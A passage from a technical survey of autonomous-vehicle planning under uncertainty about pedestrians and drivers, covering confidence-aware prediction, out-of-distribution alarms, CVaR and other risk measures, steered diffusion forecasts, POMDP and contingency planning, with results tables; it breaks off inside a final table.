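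Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters for each type of driver. The distracted driver kept constant controls and ignored the car.

| Scenario | Simulated driver | Override steps, full tube | Override steps, adjusted tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout merge | Fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Roundabout merge | Fits it roughly | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Roundabout merge | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Motorway lane change | Fits the model | 28.3 | 9.2 |
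| Motorway lane change | Fits it roughly | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Motorway lane change | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The car intervened far less around drivers who fitted the model and almost as often as before around those who didn't. It never collided, but 20 collision-free runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%, so they are weak evidence about rare failures.

Two further tests showed that the method needs both β and the game. Without β, the car modeled the distracted driver as a player in the game, overrode the planner for only 11.3 steps, and collided in 25% of runs. With β but without the game, the car treated a driver who made room for it as unpredictable and overrode the planner for 24.7 steps, about as many as with the full tube.

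Tian and colleagues then replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of human drivers, treating one vehicle in each pair as the automated car. They compared each tube with the smallest one the method could have produced, calculated afterwards from what the other driver did. The adjusted tube was much closer to this minimum than the full tube, and it flagged fewer interactions as unsafe. Even the smallest tube was more cautious than the human drivers. The replay is good evidence that the method would interfere less with ordinary driving, but it can't show whether the method would prevent a crash, because the recorded vehicles don't respond to an override.

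### Monitoring learned predictors

Engineers can add a β to a neural network, which has none of its own. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) does this for Trajectron++, a network that forecasts a bell curve over each driver's steering and acceleration. The method divides the curve's variance by β, which ranges from 1 (trust the network) down to 0.03, where the curve is almost six times as wide. The planner then uses a reachable set computed from the widened curve to determine where the other driver could be over the next 3 s.

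The method was tested on two unusual scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, with the car approaching a junction at 21 m/s (76 km/h). In one, a stationary driver started a U-turn from the far right lane, but the network kept predicting that the driver would stay put or move slowly. In the other, a driver moved off too early from a stop sign while the surrounding vehicles waited, and the network predicted that this driver would wait too.

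| Scene | Conflict detected without β | Conflict detected with β |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 10 m before the stop line | 52 m before the stop line |
| Stop sign | 6 m before the stop line | 48 m before the stop line |

With β, the car stopped before the line in both scenes, braking at less than 5 m/s². Without it, the car braked as hard as it could and crashed both times. Confidence dropped as soon as the driver did something unexpected and recovered once the network's forecasts adjusted to the new behavior. Nakamura and Bansal chose these scenes because the network was likely to fail in them, and they tuned the lower limit on β by hand to work in both. They did not measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

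*Driving is a Game* (2025) gives some evidence from wider testing. Its planner combines a learned predictor with game-based planning and relies less on the updated forecasts when they have often been wrong. This improved its time-to-collision score on two benchmarks, most clearly in lane changes, where small forecasting errors can quickly become dangerous.

Other researchers leave the forecast alone and build a separate alarm. They call this *out-of-distribution* detection, because it looks for situations unlike the training data. The predictor's output can look normal in such situations, so the alarm follows its errors instead, using a running total called CUSUM:

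S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(g(e_t) / f(e_t)))

Here e_t is the latest forecasting error, f(e_t) is how likely such an error is in ordinary driving, and g(e_t) is how likely it is in an unfamiliar situation. An error that is twice as likely in an unfamiliar situation adds 0.69 to the total, and one that is half as likely subtracts 0.69. With an alarm threshold of 3, five errors in a row that are each twice as likely in an unfamiliar situation would set off the alarm, but a single one would not.

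An error threshold that suits a quiet motorway will cause many false alarms in a city centre. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) found that forecasting errors fall into a low group and a high group. The high group contained 6% to 42% of the errors, depending on the predictor and the dataset. The paper's alarm estimates which group the current error belongs to and uses a separate threshold for each. It took 5.1 ms, compared with 38.7 ms for running several copies of the network and comparing their forecasts.

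Guo and Su's alarm took 8.2 time steps on average to detect a change when they specified exactly what errors to expect afterward, and 12.4 when they didn't. A delay of 12.4 steps is about 6 s at half a second per step, the interval at which nuScenes records positions, and 1.2 s at a tenth of a second per step. The false-alarm rate was about 0.035, which by the paper's definition means one false alarm roughly every 29 steps.

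*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes a later method that examines pairs of consecutive errors without assuming what the errors will look like after the change. The table gives its results, where an AUROC of 1 means the alarm separates ordinary and altered traffic perfectly and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Recordings | AUROC | Ordinary cases flagged when the alarm catches 95% of altered ones |
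|---|---|---|
| Motorway (NGSIM) | 0.93 | 24% |
| Mixed city traffic (nuScenes) | 0.89 | 31% |
| Dense city traffic (ApolloScape) | 0.84 | 39% |

These results are better than those of the 2025 alarm, but a car that slowed down for 39% of ordinary cases in a busy city would be far too cautious. The alarm does worst in the kind of traffic with the most pedestrians.

Guo and Su created the altered cases by shifting recorded tracks by up to 1 m, which more than doubled the predictor's average error. A pedestrian who runs into the road would produce a larger error that is easier to detect, but the run may last only a second. The average error of a 3 s forecast can't be calculated until the 3 s have passed, so an alarm based on it would come too late. Neither paper settles what the car should do after an alarm.

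*Conformal prediction* sets a safety margin directly from past errors, without first raising an alarm. If 95% of recent forecasts for 2 s ahead were wrong by less than 0.8 m, the planner stays at least 0.8 m from the forecast position. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) recalibrates such margins as the robot observes new behaviour. But a margin that covers 95% of cases on average can still miss every sudden dash, if dashes make up less than 5% of cases. The margin also grows only after the errors have occurred.

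### How early the car can find out

All these methods must observe some odd behaviour before they can respond. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculates the shortest time in which a robot could become 90% sure that its model of a person was wrong. In the simulation, the robot expected a person in a bookshop to walk to the door, and observed them every 0.45 s. Starting from even odds, the robot needed between 0.9 s and 2.7 s, even if the person moved in the most revealing way possible. It needed longer if it began by trusting the model. Detection was slowest in cramped corners, where almost any step a person could take might lead to the door.

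A car travelling at 12 m/s covers between 11 m and 33 m in that time. Model confidence therefore doesn't help with the runner in the kerb scene, who stands still like everybody else until the first step. It helps more when the odd behaviour starts several seconds earlier, for example when someone weaves along the edge of the pavement or a driver drifts across a lane, because the car can then slow down before it gets close.

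A hostile driver can also exploit the delay. Bajcsy and colleagues computed the path that would hide a person's destination from the robot for as long as possible. It was a zigzag in which every move was fairly likely for someone heading to the true destination. A driver could similarly make room for the merging car as a cooperative follower would, wait until the car has committed to the merge, and then accelerate. In Tian and colleagues' method, the tube would shrink while the driver seemed cooperative and expand again after the driver's behaviour changed. By then the car may already be inside the full tube, where no manoeuvre is certain to avoid a collision. Discounting old evidence makes the tube expand sooner, but it doesn't help a car that is already inside.

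The car also has to do this for everyone nearby. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) gave each person a separate β and a separate forecast. When two people in the laboratory stepped around each other, neither forecast had allowed for this, so both forecasts widened and one of the quadcopters waited. Low confidence thus compensated for the lack of a model of how people interact. Each forecast took about 0.15 s, so forecasting ten people one after another would take about 1.5 s, during which a car travelling at 12 m/s would cover about 18 m.

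Faster hardware has since removed much of this delay. Lu and colleagues represent each forecast as 8,192 simulated walkers and move them all at once on a graphics processor. A ten-step forecast for one person took 0.008 s, compared with 0.23 s for compiled code on an ordinary processor and 2.5 s for plain Python. With five people in a room, the system produced 11 forecasts a second.

The robot still had near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to people behaving differently from the model. At first it was also too cautious around several people, because the forecasts of where they might go filled most of the room. The team solved this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as standing still. That worked indoors with a robot moving at up to 1.1 m/s, but on a street it would prevent a car from predicting that a pedestrian standing at the kerb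 might start running.

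## Weighing rare but dangerous behaviour when scoring a plan

A car cannot detect in advance that a pedestrian will dash from a standstill. Engineers must therefore decide beforehand how much a small chance of a serious collision should count against a plan that nearly always works. The planner scores each candidate plan in each predicted future, based on collisions, delay and hard braking, then combines these scores into one. Engineers call the rule for combining them a *risk measure*.

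### The same kerb under different scores

Suppose the predictor gives a pedestrian at the kerb a 3% chance of stepping out. If they step out and the car has kept its speed, the car hits them and the plan gets a penalty of 100. Slowing avoids the collision but adds a penalty of 5 for lost time and comfort, whether or not the pedestrian steps out.

The *expected cost* is the average over all futures, weighted by probability, so keeping speed scores 0.03 × 100 = 3. The *worst case* is the highest cost in any future, which is 100. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst share α of outcomes:

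CVaR(C) = min over t of { t + E[max(0, C − t)] / α }

Here C is the plan's cost, E is the expected value, and the best t is the cost at which the worst share begins. The worst half consists of the 3% of cases in which the car hits the pedestrian and 47% in which nothing happens, so t is 0 and the score is 3 / 0.5 = 6.

With a *collision-probability limit* ε, the planner discards every plan whose chance of a collision exceeds ε, then picks the remaining plan with the lowest expected cost.

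| Rule | Keep speed | Slow down | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 3 | 5 | keeps its speed |
| Mean of the worst half | 6 | 5 | slows |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 30 | 5 | slows |
| Worst case | 100 | 5 | slows |
| Collision limit of 1% | discarded | allowed | slows |
| Collision limit of 5% | allowed | allowed | keeps its speed |

*CVaR* covers the range between the first and fourth rows. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) shows that, with two outcomes, CVaR multiplies the weight of the rare bad one by exactly 1/α until it fills the tail. Averaging over the worst half (α = 0.5) therefore gives the 3% chance a weight of 6%, and averaging over the worst tenth (α = 0.1) gives it 30%.

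CVaR gives some protection against a bad predictor. *RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) explains that CVaR equals the highest expected cost over all probability distributions that raise an outcome's probability by a factor of at most 1/α over the predictor's estimate. But this protection is limited. If the predictor puts the chance of stepping out at 0.3%, a tenth of the true figure, the worst half scores 0.6 and the worst tenth scores 3, so the car keeps its speed under both. If the predictor gives stepping out zero probability, no value of α helps.

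The costs matter as much as the risk measure. In this scene, doubling the cost of a collision has the same effect as averaging over the worst half of outcomes. If only one kerbside pedestrian in 100,000 runs out, a planner that uses expected cost will slow down only if a collision costs more than 100,000 times as much as slowing, which here means more than 500,000. Designers have to choose that ratio, and any particular figure is hard to defend.

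### Severity, time and the number of samples

A collision limit ignores how bad the collision would be. Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, therefore multiply the probability by a severity:

S = m / (m + m_o) · √(v² + v_o² − 2·v·v_o·cos θ)

Here m and v are the car's mass and speed, m_o and v_o are the other road user's, and θ is the angle between their directions. The square root is the speed at which the two meet, and the fraction is the share of that speed the other road user absorbs. A 75 kg runner crossing at 3 m/s in front of a 1,500 kg car absorbs 95%. The severity is 6.4 m/s if the car is travelling at 6 m/s, and 11.8 m/s if it is travelling at 12 m/s. The planner discards plans that exceed a limit on probability times severity. If every plan exceeds the limit, it takes the least risky one the car can physically follow.

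Limits on collision risk also differ in how they combine risk over time. The quadcopter planner of Fisac and colleagues used the highest risk at any single moment, which can underestimate the risk of the whole plan. *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) limits the chance of a collision at any point in the plan, using the sum of the risks at all the steps as an upper bound. This sum never underestimates the chance of a collision, but it can greatly overestimate it. For example, if a pedestrian has a 0.9% chance of standing in the way for ten steps, the sum is 9%, although the chance of a collision is only 0.9%.

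Most planners sample only a handful of futures. If a pedestrian has a 3% chance of stepping out, there is a 26% chance that at least one of ten samples includes it. The other 74% of the time, keeping speed scores 0 under every risk measure, including the worst case. In *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) plan against ten futures from a diffusion predictor and penalise the average shortfall in distance over the worst tenth, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The penalty accounts for severity because it grows as the two vehicles get closer. But a tenth of ten futures is one, so their CVaR is the worst of the ten.

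### Sampling the dangerous futures on purpose

Zhao and Soatto deal with the sampling problem by producing dangerous futures deliberately. They start from a diffusion predictor, which turns random noise into a plausible trajectory in stages. At each stage, the network's estimate D of the clean trajectory gives the direction in which to move the noisy trajectory y:

direction = (D(y; s, σ) − y) / σ²

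where s is the scene and σ is the amount of noise left. To make a dangerous future, the software adds a push towards the plan it is checking:

steered direction = (D(y; s, σ) − y) / σ² − λ · ∇L(D(y; s, σ), plan)

L = (1/H) · Σ ‖x_h − c_h‖₁

Here x_h is the predicted position at step h of whichever road user comes closest to the car, c_h is the car's planned position, H is the number of steps, and λ sets how strongly the trajectory is pushed towards collision. The minus sign makes the distance L shrink. (The paper prints a plus, but it describes a push towards collision.) The first term keeps pulling the trajectory back towards movements that are realistic according to the network.

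The planner then scores the plan by its expected cost under a mixture:

p_mix(y | s, plan) = (1 − w) · p(y | s) + w · p_steered(y | s, plan)

When w is 0.8, the method averages the plan's cost over two normal futures and eight steered ones. Each candidate plan gets its own steered futures, because a movement that is dangerous under one plan may be harmless under another.

In the kerb scene, suppose a share q of the steered futures ends in a collision if the car keeps its speed. Keeping speed then scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 100q, which is more than 5 once q exceeds about 5.5%. The car slows if the network can produce a plausible dash that reaches the car, and it hardly matters whether the predicted chance of such a dash is 3% or one in 100,000.

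The two normal futures matter when every option has some danger. Suppose a pedestrian is walking slowly towards the car's lane. There's a 90% chance that they keep walking, in which case the car passes ahead of them if it carries on, but arrives just as they do if it brakes. There's a 10% chance that they run, which reverses the two results.

| Score | Carry on | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 90 |
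| Mean of the worst half | 20 | 100 |
| Worst case | 100 | 100 |
| Steered futures only, if all end in a collision | 100 | 100 |
| Mixture with w = 0.8 | 82 | 98 |

Each plan has at least one future that ends in a collision, so the worst case doesn't distinguish them. In the mixture, carrying on scores better because of the normal futures.

### What the mixture achieved in simulation

Zhao and Soatto added their method to an existing rule-based planner, which proposes plans at various speeds and positions in the lane. They tested it in nuPlan, a simulator built around a large set of recorded drives. Each run scores between 0 and 100 for safety margin, progress, comfort and following the rules, but scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress. The test scenes involved a jaywalker, a jaywalker with other traffic, or a driver running a red light. The pedestrian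 runs in half of the jaywalking scenes, and the car has to slow. In the other half, the car should carry on because the pedestrian is walking slowly and braking causes the conflict.

| Planner | All scenes | Single jaywalker, running | Single jaywalker, walking slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes constant velocity | 66.2 | 53.3 | 82.8 |
| Expected cost | 79.5 | 59.2 | 100.0 |
| No collision in any sample | 81.6 | 74.4 | 92.8 |
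| Collision limit of 10% | 81.8 | 71.3 | 100.0 |
| CVaR, worst half | 83.5 | 68.3 | 100.0 |
| Worst case | 79.4 | 91.9 | 49.0 |
| Mixture | 86.6 | 74.2 | 100.0 |

Worst-case planning did far better than the other methods with runners, but far worse with slow walkers. The mixture came first overall because it never did badly, but with runners alone it did no better than a rule against any sampled collision. With red-light runners, the mixture tied with CVaR at 87.2, and the two collision limits scored about the same as plain expected cost. Zhao and Soatto suspect that the limits were too loose in that case to change the car's behaviour.

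They also varied the weight w in the single-jaywalker scenes:

| Weight on steered futures | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.6 | 80.5 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 62.1 |

Using only steered futures was much worse than using none, so the planner also needs normal ones. Steering the futures more strongly made no difference across the three nonzero strengths tested, perhaps because the planner's cost has an upper limit or because the network limits the futures to realistic movements.

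The weight of 0.8 is a design choice rather than an estimate of how many pedestrians head for the car, so the score it produces doesn't predict what will happen. The weight works if it leads to good choices, so the evidence for it depends on which scenes the test contains. Zhao and Soatto built these scenes, and they checked the weight on some of the same scenes they used for the comparison. The pedestrian enters the road in every jaywalking scene. None of the scenes has a pedestrian who stays at the kerb, as nearly everybody does, and according to the calculation above, that is when the mixture would slow the car most often. On nuPlan's standard benchmark, all the comparison planners score between 91 and 92, but the paper doesn't give a score for the mixture, so its effect on driving in ordinary traffic is unknown.

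The comparison also changes both steering and averaging. The other planners were given only normal futures, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from each change. CVaR over the same mixed futures might do as well, which would be simple to test.

Steering finds the most dangerous movements among those to which the network gives a reasonable probability. Zhao and Soatto argue that this lets the car anticipate behaviour missing from any prepared list of dangerous scenes, which is an advantage over training on such a list. But steering multiplies the network's original distribution by a factor that favours collisions, so a movement that started with zero probability should still have zero probability afterwards.

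Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) at Stanford built a planner that uses only dangerous samples. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, they trained diffusion models to generate sensor errors that would make a car collide with another vehicle at a four-way junction. The planner simulates those collisions and keeps as far as it can from the other vehicle's closest possible position. It collided less often than a standard car-following controller and was late less often. However, the other vehicle always drove normally and the danger came from misjudging its position, so the test provides little evidence about how the planner would handle erratic drivers.

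### Putting the pessimism into the predictor

Steering takes computing time while the car is driving, since the software has to generate new futures for every plan. Nishimura and colleagues do the work beforehand, by training a predictor to exaggerate danger by the right amount. They look for a biased distribution q that satisfies

E_q[C] = CVaR_p[C]

where p is the original predictor's distribution. Many distributions would do, so they train the network towards the one closest to p. For the worst half in the kerb scene, q gives stepping out a probability of 6%. An ordinary planner that averages over q then makes the same choice as a risk-averse planner that uses p, and nobody has to modify the planner.

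In a simulated test, a pedestrian crossed either quickly or slowly, and the car risked hitting the slow one. After training, the researchers made all the pedestrians 25% slower, a change the predictor had not seen. The cost below measures how close in time the car came to a collision, averaged over 500 runs.

| Predictor and planner | Samples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor, expected cost, speeds as in training | 64 | 0.23 |
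| Ordinary predictor, expected cost, slower pedestrians | 64 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary predictor, CVaR, slower pedestrians | 64 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary predictor, CVaR, slower pedestrians | 1 | 0.46 |
| Biased predictor, expected cost, slower pedestrians | 64 | 0.34 |
| Biased predictor, expected cost, slower pedestrians | 1 | 0.34 |

With one sample, CVaR equals that sample's cost, so the risk-averse planner loses its advantage. The biased predictor keeps the advantage because its single sample is already likely to be dangerous. It protects only partially, though, since the slower pedestrians still raised the cost by about half.

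Nishimura and colleagues warn that the method may fail for catastrophic events of extremely low probability. A pedestrian's sudden dash into the road is such an event. The method's training target comes from samples of the original predictor, so a dash missing from those samples has no effect on the target. On Waymo recordings, the predictor was not given the car's plan, and in one case it forecast a danger on a path the car didn't take.

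On the same recordings, the best of 16 forecasts ended an average of 3.8 m from the true position with the ordinary predictor and 10.1 m away with the predictor biased towards the worst 5% of outcomes. Such a predictor would rank near the bottom on distance scores because it is designed to overpredict bad outcomes.

### Planning against a set of driver models

Another approach drops probabilities and lists several models of how a road user might behave. Researchers call this list an *ambiguity set*. Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, choose the plan whose worst result over the set is best:

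best plan = the plan that maximises min over m of R(plan, m)

where R is the reward the plan earns if model m is correct. This is less cautious than a reachable set, because the list contains only believable drivers.

A robust planner must find each plan's worst-case score before choosing a plan. Suppose a driver on a roundabout may leave at the next exit or stay on. Entering now scores 10 if the driver leaves and 0 if they stay, while entering later scores 4 and 9. The robust planner waits, because entering later guarantees at least 4. If it instead found the best plan for each model of the driver separately and then took the lower score, it would get 9, which no single plan can guarantee.

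Leurent and colleagues ran 100 simulated roundabout entries for each planner. In one experiment the planners were not given the exits the other drivers would take, and in the other they were not given the drivers' driving styles.

| What the car doesn't know | Planner | Worst reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Knows the true model | 9.83 | 10.84 |
| Exits | Picks one model at random | 2.09 | 8.85 |
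| Exits | Plans against the whole set | 8.99 | 10.78 |
| Driving styles | Picks one model at random | 1.99 | 9.95 |
| Driving styles | Plans against the whole set | 7.88 | 10.73 |

Planning for the worst model barely worsened average performance, a sharp contrast with the slow-walker scenes. But the simulated drivers all came from the set of models the planner used, so the guarantee would not cover a drunk driver who fits none of them.

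Börve and colleagues' 2026 planner learns how likely a human driver is to brake or carry on, given how soon each vehicle will reach the crossing. It then plans for the worst case in an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a certain distance of that estimate. The distance shrinks as the data grow. In the test, both vehicles start 15 m from the crossing at 20 km/h. *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (2025) describes several earlier planners of this kind, whose collision limits hold for every distribution close to the observed data.

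| Planner | Car crosses first | Comes within 3 m | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores probabilities, guards against both choices | 1.7% | 0% | 188.6 |
| Learned from 1,000 observations | 50.0% | about 0% | 45.3 |
| Learned from 1 million | 50.3% | 0.1% | 30.5 |
| Learned from 1 billion | 55.9% | 1.2% | 24.4 |
| Knows the true probabilities | 58.8% | 2.9% | 18.9 |

After a thousand observations, the car recovers most of the performance it loses through full caution, but it recovers the rest very slowly. With the constants from this test and a 5% allowance for unlucky data, if a million observations give an estimate of 3%, the true probability could be up to about 23%. After a billion observations, it could still be up to about 10%. In the kerb scene, the car would slow in both cases. Börve and colleagues suggest their bounds are too loose. The method also assumes that the learned model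 can represent the true behaviour and that the human has only the listed choices.

### Risk scores in end-to-end planners

Other work from 2026 brings these measures into planners that learn from camera images. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, kept an existing network that proposes 64 trajectories for the car and replaced the part that ranks them. The new part imagines each trajectory under four future conditions, estimates the spread of results, and scores it by

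J = μ − 0.5 · (μ − CVaR) − 0.1 · σ

where μ is the average result, CVaR is the average of the worst fifth and σ is the spread between the four conditions. Half the weight stays on the average, so ordinary futures still count, as they do in Zhao and Soatto's mixture.

The score rose from 93.1 to 94.2 on NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other road users don't react, and from 48.3 to 51.3 on a harder version. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, it rose from 35.7 to 39.5. The car made slightly less progress on both versions of NAVSIM. The researchers added the new parts one at a time, and the risk ranking, added last, contributed 0.3 points on the first version of NAVSIM and 0.7 on the harder one. Most of the improvement came from predicting the consequences of each trajectory in more detail. Four conditions are also very few for finding a rare dash.

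*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) scores risk by averaging the lowest predicted clearances between the car and other road users, then uses observed outcomes to correct the score for prediction and sampling errors. This compensates for a predictor that is regularly too optimistic, but like other conformal margins, it can still miss rare pedestrian dashes.

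## Plans that wait and branch on what the other road user does

The planners in the previous section score each plan as if the car had to follow it to the end, but the car replans several times a second as it gathers more information about the pedestrian. A planner that allows for this can delay choosing between two options, as long as the safe one will still be possible then.

*Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of how planning only for a pedestrian's most likely intention can fail. A car approaches someone walking along the pavement and estimates a 51% probability that they will stay on it, so it speeds up to pass. The pedestrian then starts to turn, the probability drops to 35% and the car brakes, but it is now going too fast to stop in time.

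### Searching a tree of actions and observations

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a mathematical description of a decision maker who cannot see everything that matters and learns more while acting. Bai and colleagues' version has five main parts:

- States: the car's position, heading and speed, and each pedestrian's position, speed and goal. The car cannot see the goals.
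- Actions: accelerate, keep speed or decelerate.
- Transitions: pedestrians walk straight towards their goals, with a little randomness. One special goal stands for staying put.
- Observations: where everybody is, which the model treats as exact.
- Rewards: a very large penalty for getting too close to a pedestrian, a large reward for arriving, and small penalties for driving slowly and for changing speed.

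The car holds a belief over the hidden goals. The planner looks for the action with the highest value V, counting what the car will learn afterwards:

V(b) = max over a of { Σ b(s) · R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(z | b, a) · V(b′) }

The first sum averages the immediate reward R of action a over the states s, weighted by the belief b. The second averages over every observation z the car might make next. b′ is the updated belief, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

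A planner must account for future observations to compare slowing now with waiting to see what a pedestrian does. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pedestrian will cross, and the planner assigns a penalty of 5 to slowing gently now, 15 to braking hard in 1.8 s, and 100 to hitting the pedestrian. If the car will know the pedestrian's intention in 1.8 s, holding its speed until then has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 15 = 3, which is better than slowing now. If it still won't know, it will have to brake hard either way, because carrying on would have an expected penalty of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so holding its speed has a penalty of 15. Holding speed is therefore better only if the car has more than an 83% chance of finding out in time.

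The full calculation branches on every action and every observation at every step. With three actions, ten observations and five steps, the tree has 30⁵ end points, or about 24 million. Bai and colleagues use a solver called DESPOT, which samples random scenarios and keeps only the branches they reach. With 100 scenarios, that leaves at most 3⁵ × 100 = 24,300 end points. The car takes the first action of the best policy, then the solver runs again.

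To save more computing time, the system uses the POMDP only to control speed, and a separate program chooses the steering. The system drove a golf cart through a crowded campus plaza, replanning three times a second. A car travelling at 12 m/s would cover 4 m between plans.

### Crowds that make way

Bai and colleagues' simulated pedestrians walk in straight lines and ignore the car. *Autonomous Driving among Many Pedestrians* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2018) keeps the POMDP but uses a better model of walking. Each pedestrian picks the velocity closest to their preferred one that will avoid a collision in the next short stretch of time. Two pedestrians on a collision course share the adjustment equally, but a pedestrian within 1.5 m of the car takes on more of the adjustment, up to 95%.

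The team tested the model on 46 recorded pedestrians, giving it each person's true goal. Its average error over 3 s stayed below 0.4 m for 80% of them, compared with 67% for a model in which everyone walks straight to their goal and 52% for one that assumes constant velocity.

They then ran each planner 300 times in three simulated scenes, where the vehicle had to get past pedestrians who stood still, past pedestrians who walked towards it, or through a hall with 150 people. A run failed if it took longer than six minutes, and the times in the table are averages over successful runs.

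| Planner | Standing crowd | Oncoming crowd | Hall with 150 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 24 s, 17.7% collisions | 35 s, 6.3% collisions | 71 s, 3.3% collisions |
| Reacts to the nearest person | never arrived | 76 s, no collisions | 183 s, no collisions |
| POMDP, people walk straight | 27 s, no collisions | 63 s, no collisions | 105 s, no collisions |
| POMDP, people make way | 24 s, no collisions | 35 s, no collisions | 74 s, no collisions |

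The reactive planner was clearly too cautious. It waited for a standing crowd that never moved, while the last planner crept forward until people stepped aside. Creeping forward was safe in the test because the simulator moved the pedestrians with the planner's own model, in which people nearly always dodge a vehicle that gets close. The test did not include anyone who was looking at a phone or refused to move. The vehicle averaged only about 0.7 m/s in the standing crowd, and the real robot that Luo and colleagues drove through a campus plaza had a top speed of 1 m/s. At such speeds, a wrong guess about who will make way does little harm.

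### Drivers who brake and swerve at random

As with sampled forecasts, a set of 100 sampled scenarios will usually miss a collision that has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. *Interactive Planning for Autonomous Urban Driving in Adversarial Scenarios* (Luo, Meghjani and colleagues, 2021) describes a later planner that addresses this with *importance sampling*. The solver draws collisions with erratic drivers more often than their probability implies, then gives each of them less weight in the average. If it draws a one-in-1,000 collision a tenth of the time, each such scenario counts for a hundredth of its normal weight. Zhao and Soatto's mixture does not correct for the extra weight it adds.

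The hidden states are each driver's intention (keep lane, change left, or change right) and driving style, which can be normal, erratic in speed, erratic in steering, or erratic in both. A neural network classifies the style from one second of movement. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 64% for fixed rules. The planner combines these classifications over time.

Each planner drove through 100 simulated scenes with erratic drivers and 100 with normal ones. The paper's title uses "adversarial" loosely to describe drivers who brake, speed up or swerve at random.

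| Planner | Collisions, erratic drivers | Travel time, erratic drivers | Travel time, normal drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes everybody is erratic | 0% | 121.5 s | 162 s |
| Assumes everybody is rational | 12% | 60.8 s | 63 s |
| Trusts its likeliest guess | 17% | 62 s | 61.3 s |
| Keeps a belief over styles | 0% | 72 s | 63.2 s |

No planner collided with normal drivers. The planner with a belief took about 11 s longer to stay safe when drivers were erratic, and almost no extra time when they weren't. The planner that trusted its most likely guess did worse than the one that assumed everybody was rational, perhaps because a wrong guess about an erratic driver is worse than no guess. But 100 scenes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%, and the researchers built the scenes around the same driving styles that their planner is designed to detect.

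They also tested the planner on a public road in Singapore, while a human who knew nothing about the test drove the car. The planner's suggestions matched what the driver did around one vehicle that swerved and another that kept braking. This was closer to an open-loop test than a closed-loop one, because the planner's errors could not affect the car.

### One opening, then a separate continuation for each mode

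*Contingency planning* is a cheaper relative of the POMDP. It assumes that the car will learn everything it needs at a single moment, the *branching time* t_b. The plan has one opening movement, which must be safe in every mode, and a separate continuation for each mode afterwards. Mustafa and colleagues write the problem as

min { J(opening) + Σ p(λ) · J(continuation for λ) }

where J is the cost of each part and p(λ) is the probability of mode λ. The tree now splits once, with one branch per mode, instead of splitting at every step on every observation.

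Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb is 40 m ahead and the car is travelling at 12 m/s. If they set off now at a normal walk, they will be in the car's 2 m wide path from about 2.1 s to 3.6 s, and the car would arrive after 3.3 s. The car needs 18 m to stop, so it can hold its speed for 22 m, or about 1.8 s. By then, a pedestrian who set off at once will have walked 2.6 m, and the car is unlikely to mistake them for one who is waiting. The car therefore plans to hold 12 m/s for up to 1.8 s, then brake at 6 m/s² if the pedestrian is walking and carry on if not.

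A planner that uses a single plan for both futures has to include a stop. The most comfortable way to stop is to brake at once, at about 2.1 m/s². By the time it becomes clear, after 1.8 s, that the pedestrian is waiting, the car has slowed unnecessarily to 9.2 m/s.

The latest possible branching time depends heavily on speed:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time the car can wait, from 40 m |
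|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 18 m | 1.8 s |
| 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 2.7 s |
| 8 m/s | 9.3 m | 3.8 s |
| 6 m/s | 6 m | 5.7 s |

A car that slows slightly in the opening of its plan gets more time to watch the pedestrian, and a contingency planner can find this compromise on its own. The more likely the pedestrian is to cross, the more the planner favours an opening that makes stopping easy.

### Choosing the branching time

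If the plan branches too early, it relies on knowledge that the car won't have yet. Branching too late makes the car drive more cautiously than it needs to, because the shared opening of the plan has to suit incompatible futures for longer. Zheng and colleagues point out that a branching time of zero assumes the car already knows the mode, while branching at the end of the plan gives a single plan for all modes.

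Mustafa and colleagues combined contingency planning with probabilities for the other drivers' intentions and their limit on collision probability times severity. They ran each planner 100 times at a simulated T-junction and 100 times at a crossroads where the car had to turn left. Both scenes included at least two other drivers who might get in the way. The plans covered 5 s and branched at 2.4 s.

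| Planner | Distance covered, T-junction | Closest approach, T-junction | Average speed, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan for all modes | 83.2 m | 2.1 m | 5.9 m/s |
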